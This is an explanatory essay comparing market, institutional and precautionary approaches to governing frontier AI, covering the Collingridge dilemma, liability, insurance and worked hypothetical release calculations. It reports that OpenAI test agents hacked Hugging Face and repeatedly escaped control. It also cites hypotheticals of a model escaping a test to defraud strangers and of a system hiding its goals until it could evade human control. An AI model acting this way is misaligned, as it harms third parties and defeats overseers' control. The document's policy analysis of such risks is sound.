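# Markets, institutions and precaution: political philosophies of governing advanced AI

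## What is being governed and why it is hard

AI governance is the set of laws, institutions, policies and norms that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). It includes company policies and professional standards as well as government action. In *AI Governance*, a chapter of an Oxford handbook on the subject, Dafoe also uses the term for the aspiration that these arrangements lead to good decisions. The dispute here is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them. People who agree that these models are powerful still disagree about what should govern them. Some would rely on markets and existing law, some on public institutions that can test models and intervene, and some on restraint until developers have shown that a model is safe.

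### Frontier models and their makers

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks rather than one specialised function. The same model can draft a contract, write software or carry out a series of actions on a computer. Developers expose a model to very large quantities of text, images and other data, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions or trillions of numerical settings to improve its output. Because developers do not write out instructions for each task, they have to test the model to find out what it can do. They cannot always predict which abilities will appear, and often they cannot trace why a given input led to a given output.

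Few organisations can afford to build a leading AI system from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues use an estimate that training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the main developers in the United States, and DeepSeek is one of several in China. Of the notable models that appeared in 2024, 64.5% came from the US and 24.2% from China.

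Nobody can list AI's uses in advance. Dafoe classes AI with printing, steam power and electricity as a general purpose technology, one that is a valuable input to many activities and makes further inventions possible. Early versions of such technologies may look harmless and not very useful, but their effects build up over several generations of improvement. Most also have military applications that are hard to separate from the peaceful ones.

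Testing before release catches only some faults. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers adjusted language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models did. Because products in healthcare, finance and education are built on the same few models, one fault can affect many of them at once, including abroad. The country that suffers the harm may have no authority over the developer, and a developer that dislikes one country's rules may move to another.

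### Costs that fall on others

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Pollution is the usual example of a harmful externality, and invention is the usual example of a helpful one. When externalities are large, a decision can be good for the person who makes it but bad overall, or the reverse. According to Dafoe, much of governance consists of building institutions that bring these costs and benefits into the decision.

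People harmed by AI systems they neither sell nor use are sometimes easy to identify. When someone uses an image model to make a sexual picture of a real person without consent, the harm to the victim doesn't appear in anyone's financial accounts. Bengio and colleagues note that competition adds to the problem, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Governments can face a similar choice if they believe that other countries are not taking comparable measures.

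In a larger case, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, in July 2026. Agents are models that act on computers with limited supervision. California sued OpenAI on November 16. According to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that company officials told the attorney general's office about OpenAI losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It added that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. Whatever the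 court decides, some of the harm from the tests fell on Hugging Face, which was not running them.

Safety research raises the opposite difficulty, because much of it is a public good. A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that its provider cannot easily withhold from people who do not pay. Information tends to have both features. If a company develops and publishes a way to stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen, its rivals and developers abroad can copy it. The company pays the full cost of the research but gets only part of the benefit, so companies left to themselves will tend to do less of it than everyone together would want. They still have some incentive to do it, since customers pay for models that behave reliably.

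A government can try to prevent harmful externalities through tests, licences, conditions on release or bans, or it can respond after the harm through lawsuits, fines and compensation. California's suit takes the second approach. The state wants a court order against the practices, repayment of the money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. Responding afterwards leaves harmless activity alone and gives the court much better information, because it can examine something that actually happened. It works badly when the damage is too large to repair or the product cannot be recalled, as with an open-weight model once its developers have let the public download its trained settings.

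### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

Governments struggle to decide whether to regulate a technology early or late, partly because they generally don't know early on what it will do, as the British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) applies his best-known line to AI, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive. This combination of too little knowledge early on and too little power later is called the Collingridge dilemma.

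Suppose a hospital has relied on one model for two years to write its patient notes, and has retrained its staff and rebuilt its record system around it. A regulator who now finds a fault has to weigh it against the disruption of removing the model, which would not have occurred on the first day. The regulator also needs the means to act. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, lists these as technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support, and argues that the conditions that favour knowledge often conflict with those that favour control. Shen (2026), in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, thinks AI makes the dilemma worse because models change quickly, their workings are opaque, and they spread across many sectors in which one failure can set off others.

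The pacing problem is that law changes more slowly than technology. When Congress rewrote US copyright law in 1976, it tried to use technology-neutral language, but home video recorders and later digital streaming still led to disputes that lawmakers had not foreseen. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which gives this example, describes lawmakers' choice as one between "reckless action" on too few facts and "paralysis". In *Radical Optionality* (2026), the legal researchers Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 as an example of haste. The Act regulated home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed.

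Some AI rules apply only to models whose training used more than a set amount of computation. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by using more computation each time someone uses it, which makes the training threshold a poorer guide to what the model can do. It is hard even to describe AI's progress quickly enough. The leaders of the international safety report published an early update to their 2025 edition because a yearly publication could not capture the pace of change, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

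Writers often mention the two problems together, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats the pacing problem as compounding the dilemma, but they are separate. A legislature that could pass a law in a week would have solved the pacing problem, but early on it would still not know what to write. A government with perfect foresight and a ten-year legislative process would pass the right law too late. Adam Thierer, an American defender of lightly regulated technology, has called the dilemma a restatement of the pacing problem with an implicit case for early control. He has a point about how people use the idea, but his claim seems logically wrong, because the dilemma describes two bad positions and does not by itself settle which is worse.

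Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma": early action may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out: keeping rules flexible enough to follow the evidence, or studying possible futures early enough to prepare for them. Collingridge himself favoured trial and error. He wanted societies to proceed in small steps, choose technologies they could still alter, and limit the damage from mistakes. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma more than they engage with his arguments. His advice is harder to follow with frontier AI than with most technologies. At least 700 million people were using leading systems every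 week by the end of 2025, so a new release can reach a large part of the world before anyone has learned much from the last one.

### Three questions that the debate runs together

Any proposal for governing AI has to address effectiveness, legitimacy and accountability. Effectiveness is whether an instrument, such as a licence, a lawsuit or a voluntary standard, would reduce harm at a tolerable cost. Legitimacy is the right to decide for others, which is different from the ability to decide well. Accountability means that a person must explain a decision to a body that can judge it and impose consequences.

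Much of the argument over governing AI confuses effectiveness, legitimacy and accountability. If officials do not understand AI, their rules may be ineffective, but that does not give the companies, which understand it better, the right to choose what risks everybody else will run. The objection that nobody elected the head of an AI company is about legitimacy, and does not show that an elected legislature would write a workable rule. An agency with both expertise and a lawful mandate may still answer to no one when it gets a decision wrong.

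Dafoe's checklist for judging whether an institution fits a problem separates some of these issues. He asks whether the institution covers the right territory and subject, legitimately represents the people concerned, has technical and institutional competence, and has enough influence to change behaviour. The checklist has no separate item for accountability, which matters a good deal in the California case because an attorney general can hardly judge conduct that a company does not explain. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted correspondence.

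### The market, institutional and precautionary positions

Supporters of the market position believe that companies should be free to release new technology by default, and that society should deal with harms after they appear. They call this permissionless innovation. They want government to enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. A related view in law is known as the "Law of the Horse", after the American judge Frank Easterbrook's argument that general legal principles are enough for a new technology.

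Supporters of the institutional position think that private incentives and general law leave outsiders to bear too much of the harm. They want public bodies with the staff, information and authority to examine models and intervene. In *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025) reject Easterbrook's view on similar grounds, arguing that AI's opacity, autonomy and systemic risks require governance specific to the technology.

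Under the precautionary position, the possibility of serious harm can justify restricting an activity before anyone has proved the harm. The precautionary principle is a family of rules with this structure. The strictest forbid an activity until whoever wants to undertake it has shown that it is not dangerous.

Real proposals mix these positions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes transparency and reporting requirements, which belong to the institutional position, and invokes a version of the precautionary principle that weighs the drawbacks of regulating as well as those of failing to regulate. California requires frontier developers by law to publish their policies on catastrophic risk, but it brought its case against OpenAI under a general statute on unfair business practices. Winter and Bullock combine light regulation now with heavy spending on government's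 capacity to regulate later, a strategy they call radical optionality. They also point out that hardly anyone who favours free markets would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement is about how powerful AI will become.

### An invented release

A hypothetical example illustrates the disagreement, using figures that do not estimate the risk of any real model. A company with assets of $50 billion can release a new model. The release would gain the company $2 billion and everyone else $8 billion, perhaps through cheaper services or better medicine. It would also carry a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs other people $2 trillion.

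Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of a $2 trillion loss is an expected harm of $20 billion. For now, we assume that nobody can make the company pay for an accident.

| | Gain from release | Expected harm | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | $2 billion | $0 | +$2 billion |
| Everyone else | $8 billion | $20 billion | −$12 billion |
| Society as a whole | $10 billion | $20 billion | −$10 billion |

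The company has a reason to release a model that leaves society $10 billion worse off in expectation. Even if a court held it responsible after an accident, its entire assets would cover only 2.5% of the damage. The calculation treats a 1% chance of losing $2 trillion as equivalent to a guaranteed loss of $20 billion, which not everyone accepts for catastrophes.

Externalities can also keep a beneficial model off the market. If there were no accident, but extra costs turned the company's $2 billion gain into a $1 billion loss, the company would hold the model back even though releasing it would leave society as a whole $7 billion better off.

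With the original gains, release breaks even for society when the chance of an accident is 0.5%. At 0.1%, the expected harm falls to $2 billion and society comes out $8 billion ahead. The result therefore depends heavily on a probability that no one can observe directly. A safe record gives only limited evidence about that probability. If every release carried an independent 1% risk, ten in a row would still pass without an accident about 90% of the time, compared with about 99% at a 0.1% risk.

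## The case for leaving AI to markets and existing law

Few supporters of the market position want no law at all. Thierer, who works at the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, set out his version of permissionless innovation in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). It makes an exception for technologies that pose a concrete, near-term threat, according to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*. The argument for applying permissionless innovation to AI has four premises.

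1. New technologies have usually brought large net benefits, so delay has a cost.
2. Knowledge of a technology's uses and faults lies scattered among many people, and no central authority can collect it.
3. Courts, competition and existing law can correct most errors after they appear.
4. Regulators also make errors, tend to serve the firms they regulate, and rarely withdraw a rule that has failed.

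If all four hold, restricting AI in advance will usually cost more than it saves. The evidence for them is uneven.

### The cost of delay

More's *The Proactionary Principle*, which grew out of a 2004 summit on technological progress, places the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction. He wants decision-makers to count the opportunities lost by abandoning a technology and to treat technological risks on the same basis as natural ones. He argues that if earlier societies had applied the precautionary principle widely, people would have gone without chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays. The investor Marc Andreessen went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths and that deaths a blocked AI could have prevented are a form of murder.

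Much of the evidence comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and took until 1978 to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. According to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 essay against pre-release approval of AI models, experts estimate that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials get the blame when a drug has an unexpected side effect, but seldom when people die waiting for a drug, so they tend to delay approval. The essay also contrasts the 10 to 15 years needed to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model often lasts. That comparison is weaker because the time needed to develop a drug includes laboratory research and clinical trials as well as the regulator's review.

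Winter and Bullock, who want government to prepare for regulation, accept that new technologies have typically left society better off in the long run. But that average is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster, and the historical record could not include a disaster that nobody survived. Many of the successful technologies also developed under safety rules. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, mocked Anthropic's chief executive for wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *Fortune* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. History supports a presumption against banning a technology more strongly than it supports one against regulating it.

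More's burden of proof also favours some people over others. In *Knowing and acting*, Holbrook and Briggle (2013) point out that how much knowledge people demand before acting probably depends on what they stand to gain or lose. In their example, fossil fuel companies profit from production but do not bear the full burden of contamination, while people who might lose their clean water would rather wait.

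### Knowledge that no regulator can collect

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) made the classic argument against central direction. He argued that economic planning draws on knowledge that no single mind possesses, much of it about "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which vessels are sailing half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities will be gone next week. Statistics cannot capture such facts, so the decisions that depend on them have to stay with the person on the spot.

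That person still needs some information about the rest of the economy, and prices provide it. Suppose someone finds a new use for tin, or a tin mine closes. The price of tin rises, and people who use tin buy less of it without learning which happened. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, although perhaps only a handful know the cause.

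The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson applies this to technology law in *Law Proofing the Future*. He argues that agencies struggle to hire people who understand machine learning, and that even expert staff would lack context, such as how users behave and how firms adjust their algorithms after release. This is convincing for the uses of AI, because no ministry could have listed in advance what accountants, farmers and teachers would do with a language model.

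The argument from dispersed knowledge is less convincing when applied to AI's dangers. Hayek allowed that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, though he added that someone must first choose the experts. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is largely a scientific question, and a specialist team can investigate it more safely than millions of customers can. Thierer (2025), in his testimony for the House hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, relies on a similar point when he argues that Congress should displace state rules on frontier models. He says state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence that federal officials have. He would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation oversee frontier model safety, with more money and authority if Congress agrees. His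 proposal therefore accepts that a central authority can hold some of the relevant knowledge.

Prices also leave out externalities. The price of tin rises when somebody needs it more, but an AI subscription's price does not include the risk that the model imposes on strangers. Hayek argued for "decentralized planning by many separate persons", which he distinguished from handing the planning to organised industries, which he called monopoly. Only a few companies can build frontier models, so decisions about what to release are far more concentrated than in the markets he had in mind.

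### Old laws and captured regulators

Dickinson's strongest examples of old law coping with new technology are deceptive websites. An online shop that displays a fake countdown timer or hides a recurring charge behind a pre-ticked box is using a recent technique for an old kind of deception. The common law of fraud covers deliberate misrepresentation, and the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914, as amended, forbids deceptive practices without requiring proof of intent. Thierer cites the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which stated in 2024 that the state's consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI as they do to anything else. Courts can also order compensation for injuries, though this remedy has its own difficulties. Competition also helps where customers can see a fault and leave.

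These methods all require that someone can detect the harm, trace it to a cause, and repair it or pay for it. This is fairly often possible when a shopper is cheated.

New rules have their own failures, and critics of regulation especially emphasize regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to favor the firms it regulates. The economist George Stigler gave the theory its standard form in 1971. A company spends more than the public on influencing a rule about its own industry because it has a great deal at stake, while each member of the public has little. Dickinson adds that regulators of a fast-moving technology must get much of their information from the firms they regulate, which have reason to recommend their own practices as the standard.

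He illustrates this with California's 2018 privacy law, which legislators hurried to pass because they feared that voters would approve a stricter version by ballot initiative. They relied partly on wording from lobbyists and industry insiders, and the law contained vague definitions and exceptions that favoured the industry. Large firms could absorb the compliance costs more easily than small ones. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged this advantage in 2018, saying that more rules suit a company with Facebook's resources better than one that is just starting. Reason's *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026) quotes his remarks against today's AI companies. A second 2026 essay, *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, quotes Sacks accusing Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

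The California case is evidence that industry influence weakens laws, but not that such laws are worthless. Dickinson grants that this one meaningfully expanded users' rights and that everyone involved may have acted in good faith. A company's support for a rule also does not prove that the rule is bad, because companies oppose rules out of self-interest too. Lawmakers can reduce the burden on small firms by exempting them, but this does not stop large firms from shaping the text.

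The claim that regulators rarely retreat has some support. Dickinson describes how changing a rule takes so many procedures that agencies avoid doing it, which administrative lawyers call ossification. Exceptions include the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, in which Congress dismantled much of its control over air travel, and the 2025 vote by Colorado's legislators to delay their own AI law before it took effect.

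Governments can also act without a law written for AI. On June 12, 2026, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers to comply. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* compares the episode to a country whose drug policy goes from "implausibly laissez-faire" to incomprehensibly strict within weeks. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* treats such unexplained orders as worse than formal licensing, and calls on Congress to write clear standards and transparent procedures for frontier models. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, also favours light-touch legislation. By late 2026, some of the best-known opponents of AI regulation wanted a statute, partly to limit officials' power to act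 without one.

### Rights, efficiency and capture as separate claims

Writers who favour markets often move between three claims that have different grounds. The libertarian claim is that people have a right to build and publish software without anyone's permission. Montana has passed a "right to compute" law that protects access to computing resources, and Thierer suggests that other states consider one. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that mandatory approval for tools that generate speech looks like an unconstitutional prior restraint, a government block on expression before publication. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, extends the worry to officials' power to punish AI companies, which is only loosely limited.

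Proof that markets produce worse results would not defeat a right of this kind, because people do not lose a right whenever exercising it is inefficient. A stronger objection is that a right to build does not include a right to endanger strangers. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick accepted in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a community may prohibit some risky activities if it compensates the people whom the prohibition disadvantages.

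The efficiency claim is that markets and general law produce better results than rules made in advance. Someone could accept this claim on Hayek's grounds even if they believed that nobody has a right to build AI and that every regulator is honest. The claim fails where outsiders suffer serious harm. In the hypothetical release described earlier, a company that scrupulously followed market signals would still have released the model.

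The anti-capture claim, that rules end up protecting incumbents, does not by itself justify leaving AI to markets, because it can be true even if markets serve the public badly and nobody has a right to build. A socialist who accepts it may conclude that the state should own the AI companies. Someone who fears AI may prefer a flat ban to a detailed licence, reasoning that a short rule gives lobbyists less to work with. In a February 2025 speech in Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned both that restrictions would benefit incumbents and that they would paralyse a promising technology. The second warning could be true even if the first were false.

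### Nuclear power and private nuclear weapons

Winter and Bullock use nuclear technology both to support the market position and to show its limit. They write that excessive regulation arguably made nuclear power too expensive to compete, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that cheaper reactors would have prevented. These deaths are hard to see because no accident caused them.

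Regulation may explain only part of the rise in nuclear construction costs. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the increase at American plants between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as the supervision of labour. They also found that safety rules accounted for only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings. Some of the supervision may itself have been a response to regulators, so the study does not rule out a larger role for regulation. The analogy with AI is also imperfect, because cancelling a reactor may leave a coal plant polluting for decades, while customers waiting for a delayed model keep the previous one and go without the improvement for the length of the delay.

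Each of the claims above can be tested against Winter and Bullock's extreme case, the private purchase of nuclear weapons. No plausible property right covers a weapon that can destroy a city, and no fine or lawsuit could compensate for the damage. Defence contractors may well influence nuclear policy, but nobody concludes from this that the government should let citizens buy warheads.

A defender of permissionless innovation can reply that a warhead has one use, while a language model has many harmless ones. The reply is correct but doesn't settle the question. The warhead example shows that some technologies are too dangerous to leave to markets and existing law, but not whether any AI model is one of them.

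### Harm that nobody can undo

The premise that society can correct errors after they appear fails when the harm is irreversible. A hypothetical calculation shows why this premise matters. A technology brings benefits worth 10 a year for 30 years, but it has a hidden flaw with a 10% chance of surfacing in any year. Developers could find and remove the flaw by testing for five years before release, but the delay would forfeit benefits worth 50.

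| | Release now | Test for five years first |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw costs 50 once, and developers then fix it | about 252 | 250 |
| The flaw ends all benefits for good | about 86 | 250 |

If developers can repair the flaw, releasing at once is slightly better, which favors the market position. If they cannot, early release loses about two thirds of the value. The table includes only lost benefits, so any further damage would widen that gap. It also assumes that testing works, which supporters of the market position doubt because many faults appear only in use. Five years of testing that found nothing would lose benefits worth 50.

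The other premises still hold, though less firmly. Regulators are still fallible when the stakes are high, and knowledge of how people use AI is still scattered. But a long record of net benefits is less reassuring, because it comes mostly from technologies whose accidents left people able to learn from them.

More's principle leaves some room to address this problem, though his followers seldom stress it. He would prioritize restrictions that address irreversible or persistent effects over those that address passing ones, immediate threats over distant ones, and more certain threats over less certain ones. A catastrophe from AI could be irreversible but also distant and uncertain, and he does not explain which consideration should then prevail. He also requires a harm to be both significantly probable and severe before anyone considers a restriction, which seems to exclude a 1% chance of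 catastrophe unless 1% counts as significant. His revised text, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), adds that decision-makers should set a trigger for revisiting each decision, which is sensible for restrictions but cannot help with a release that nobody can reverse.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their reply on how slowly new technologies are adopted, rather than on faith in markets. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish inventing a method from building products, and both from the slower process by which people and organisations change how they work. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and production around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution to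 slow adoption further in fields where mistakes are dangerous, which would give society time to notice problems and respond.

They therefore favour resilience over restricting who may build powerful models. Resilience is the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, and ways to build it include giving defenders good AI tools and hardening the systems that an attacker would target. They argue that attempts to keep the technology in a few hands are difficult to enforce and create single points of failure. They also support incident reporting and more technical expertise in government, so their programme is not laissez-faire.

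By late 2026 the evidence counted against part of this picture. Hundreds of millions of people use AI every week, and Kahn reported in August 2026 that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. Neither figure proves that organisations have rebuilt their work around AI, which is the slow step in Narayanan and Kapoor's account. But AI companies have quickly changed their own work. Winter and Bullock cite engineers at some leading laboratories who report that current models write a significant majority of the code used to create the next ones. If capabilities improve fastest inside the companies that build them, slow adoption elsewhere does little to hold back that improvement.

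Slow adoption also protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested, so caution by hospitals and banks could not have prevented the break-in. Resilience helped more, since OpenAI tightened its security and paused some of its training for two weeks, and the companies could investigate and repair the damage. A pathogen designed with a model's help could also cause harm without the model being widely adopted, but people could not repair that damage the way a company restores its servers.

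## Liability, insurance and private regulators

People who trust markets can agree that outsiders bear too much of AI's risk without wanting an official to decide which models reach the public. They can instead try to shift that risk to the companies through lawsuits, insurance or private inspectors. These approaches differ in who sets the safety standard, who checks that a company meets it, and who pays for an accident.

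### Negligence and strict liability

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. In the United States, most of it comes from tort law, the mainly state-level law on wrongful injuries. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that tort law is already the country's default way of governing frontier AI. Under negligence, a company pays only if it took less care than it should have. Judges and juries decide afterwards what care was due, the victims' lawyers look for a lapse, and the victims bear losses that occurred despite proper care. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. It therefore has its own reason to buy any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent, so nobody outside the company has to define proper care.

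Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants strict liability for AI developers. His *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) argues that liability should be central to AI governance, not just a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives, because it directly addresses the risk that developers impose on others. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he criticizes current American law for requiring proof of negligence and greatly limiting punitive damages, payments beyond what compensates the victim.

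Ball thinks liability is the wrong tool for harms that customers cause with a model. Phone companies do not compensate the people their customers defraud, and a developer of general-purpose intelligence could foresee almost any misuse. Victims would also tend to sue the richest company in the chain, regardless of who was most at fault. But he accepts liability for what a developer's own systems do. His example was an OpenAI model that escapes from a test and starts defrauding strangers. Something fairly similar happened at Hugging Face the following year.

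Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but a victim still has to prove who caused the harm. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), Hugging Face asked for a full log of the agents' actions, and OpenAI had not agreed by early September. Courts can order a defendant to produce records, which partly answers the objection, but only after the victim has identified a defendant. A duty to keep logs and report incidents would help more than court orders.

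### The invented release with liability added

In the hypothetical release described earlier, a company with $50 billion in assets gains $2 billion, other people gain $8 billion, and there is a 1% chance of a $2 trillion accident. Even if the company is strictly liable, it cannot pay more than it owns. Its expected loss is therefore $0.5 billion, which is less than its gain, so it releases the model. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because a court can award more damages against it than anyone can collect.

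Now suppose a $1 billion safeguard would cut the chance of an accident to 0.1%. It would reduce expected harm to society by $18 billion but the company's expected payments by only $0.45 billion, so the company would not buy it.

Compulsory insurance for the whole loss changes the result. A fair premium equals the expected harm, so it is $20 billion without the safeguard and $2 billion with it.

| Expected result of releasing | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
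|---|---|---|
| Company, with liability capped by its assets | +$1.5 billion | +$0.95 billion |
| Company, with full insurance at a fair price | −$18 billion | −$1 billion |
| Society as a whole | −$10 billion | +$7 billion |

The fully insured company would pay for all of the harm but collect only a fifth of the gains. It would lose $1 billion even with the safeguard, so it withholds a release now worth $7 billion to society. Capped liability deters too little, but full liability can deter too much when most of the benefits go to other people.

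A legislature could aim between the two. If the company had to be able to pay between about $111 billion and $1 trillion, it would buy the safeguard and release the model. But legislators would need to know the probabilities and the benefits to find that range. They could also require full insurance and pay the company a little over $1 billion for the good it does to others.

Negligence avoids the excess in a different way. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that it is negligent to omit a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. By that test the company must buy the safeguard but then owes nothing for accidents that still happen, so it releases and earns $1 billion. However, it would also release if the safeguard cut the risk only to 0.6%, which would leave society $3 billion worse off. And a company that can pay at most $50 billion would still find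 it cheaper to be negligent.

### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes punitive damages when a smaller AI accident reveals the risk of a much larger one, so that companies pay before a catastrophe whose damages they could not cover. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* observes that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters after which compensation would not be feasible. *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, in Noema, gives the example of an AI system used by a drug company that shows it is pursuing goals its users did not intend while the damage is still limited. A shrewder system might have behaved well until it could escape human control. Ordinary damages would cover only the injuries that occurred, so Weil would have the court add a charge for the disaster that the same decision to deploy could have caused.

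In the hypothetical release, the company's assets leave $19.5 billion of expected harm uncovered. If the fault also had a 40% chance of causing a small accident, punitive damages of about $49 billion for that accident would make up the difference, and the company could just about pay them. At a 10% chance, the damages would have to be $195 billion, nearly four times its assets. Punitive damages therefore work only if small accidents are common or insurance covers the damages. The jury would also have to estimate the risk of a disaster that did not happen, and an estimate of 1% instead of 0.1% would make the damages roughly ten times as large.

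A company facing such damages might eliminate small accidents but leave the catastrophic risk unchanged. Weil acknowledges this problem in a reply to a reader of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would make the damages depend heavily on how much preventing the small harm also reduces the catastrophic risk. That helps only if courts can measure the connection. In a post for LawAI, he concedes that liability is poorly suited to catastrophes that give no warning. He adds that courts could not sensibly hold a company responsible for harm that results from its progress pushing rivals to move faster and less carefully.

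### Insurers as regulators

Compulsory insurance deals with the cap directly. A legislature sets how much cover a developer must hold, insurers decide which precautions to require and check that they are in place, and the developer pays a premium that should fall with the risk. After an accident, the insurer pays. Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, and American motor insurers later funded an institute whose crash tests have shaped car design for decades. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil would make the required cover rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international safety report, has called for compulsory liability insurance modelled on the nuclear industry's.

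Insurers have mostly moved toward excluding AI risks from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. More than 60 insurers have filed for AI exclusions. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that state regulators approved over 80% of the requests, with Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approving the most. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover if a plaintiff merely alleged that AI was involved. Some of these filings are precautionary. AIG, for example, obtained permission for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it.

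Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. They found that insurers explicitly cover some losses and exclude others. Other losses fall under older policies that do not mention AI, and some fall outside ordinary private insurance. Specialist insurers sell AI cover, but Allen puts their limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. The invented company would need about $61 billion of insurance on top of its assets to reach the bottom of the useful range, about 200 times OpenAI's reported cover.

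Insurers can pool the risk of house fires because few houses burn at the same time. A fault in one widely used AI model could produce thousands of claims at once, and insurers have little past data to price them. They also cannot easily see how customers use AI, so they cannot tell careful customers from careless ones.

The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that these worries would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyberattacks. But Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found in 2025 that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and routinely reimbursed ransom payments. An AI insurance market could therefore grow large without making its customers much more careful.

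Governments have sometimes backed private insurers against the largest losses. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American nuclear operator carries a first layer of cover, the whole industry funds a second, and the federal government backs both. A July 2026 report by insurers and AI researchers outlines an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. In a $2 trillion accident, those layers would pay one or two per cent of the cost. Taxpayers or victims would bear the rest, so most of the externality would remain.

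The shortage of data may be easier to fix. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* recommends copying the US terrorism insurance programme, which makes insurers estimate every year what they would lose in attacks that have never happened.

### Private regulators and the problem of leniency

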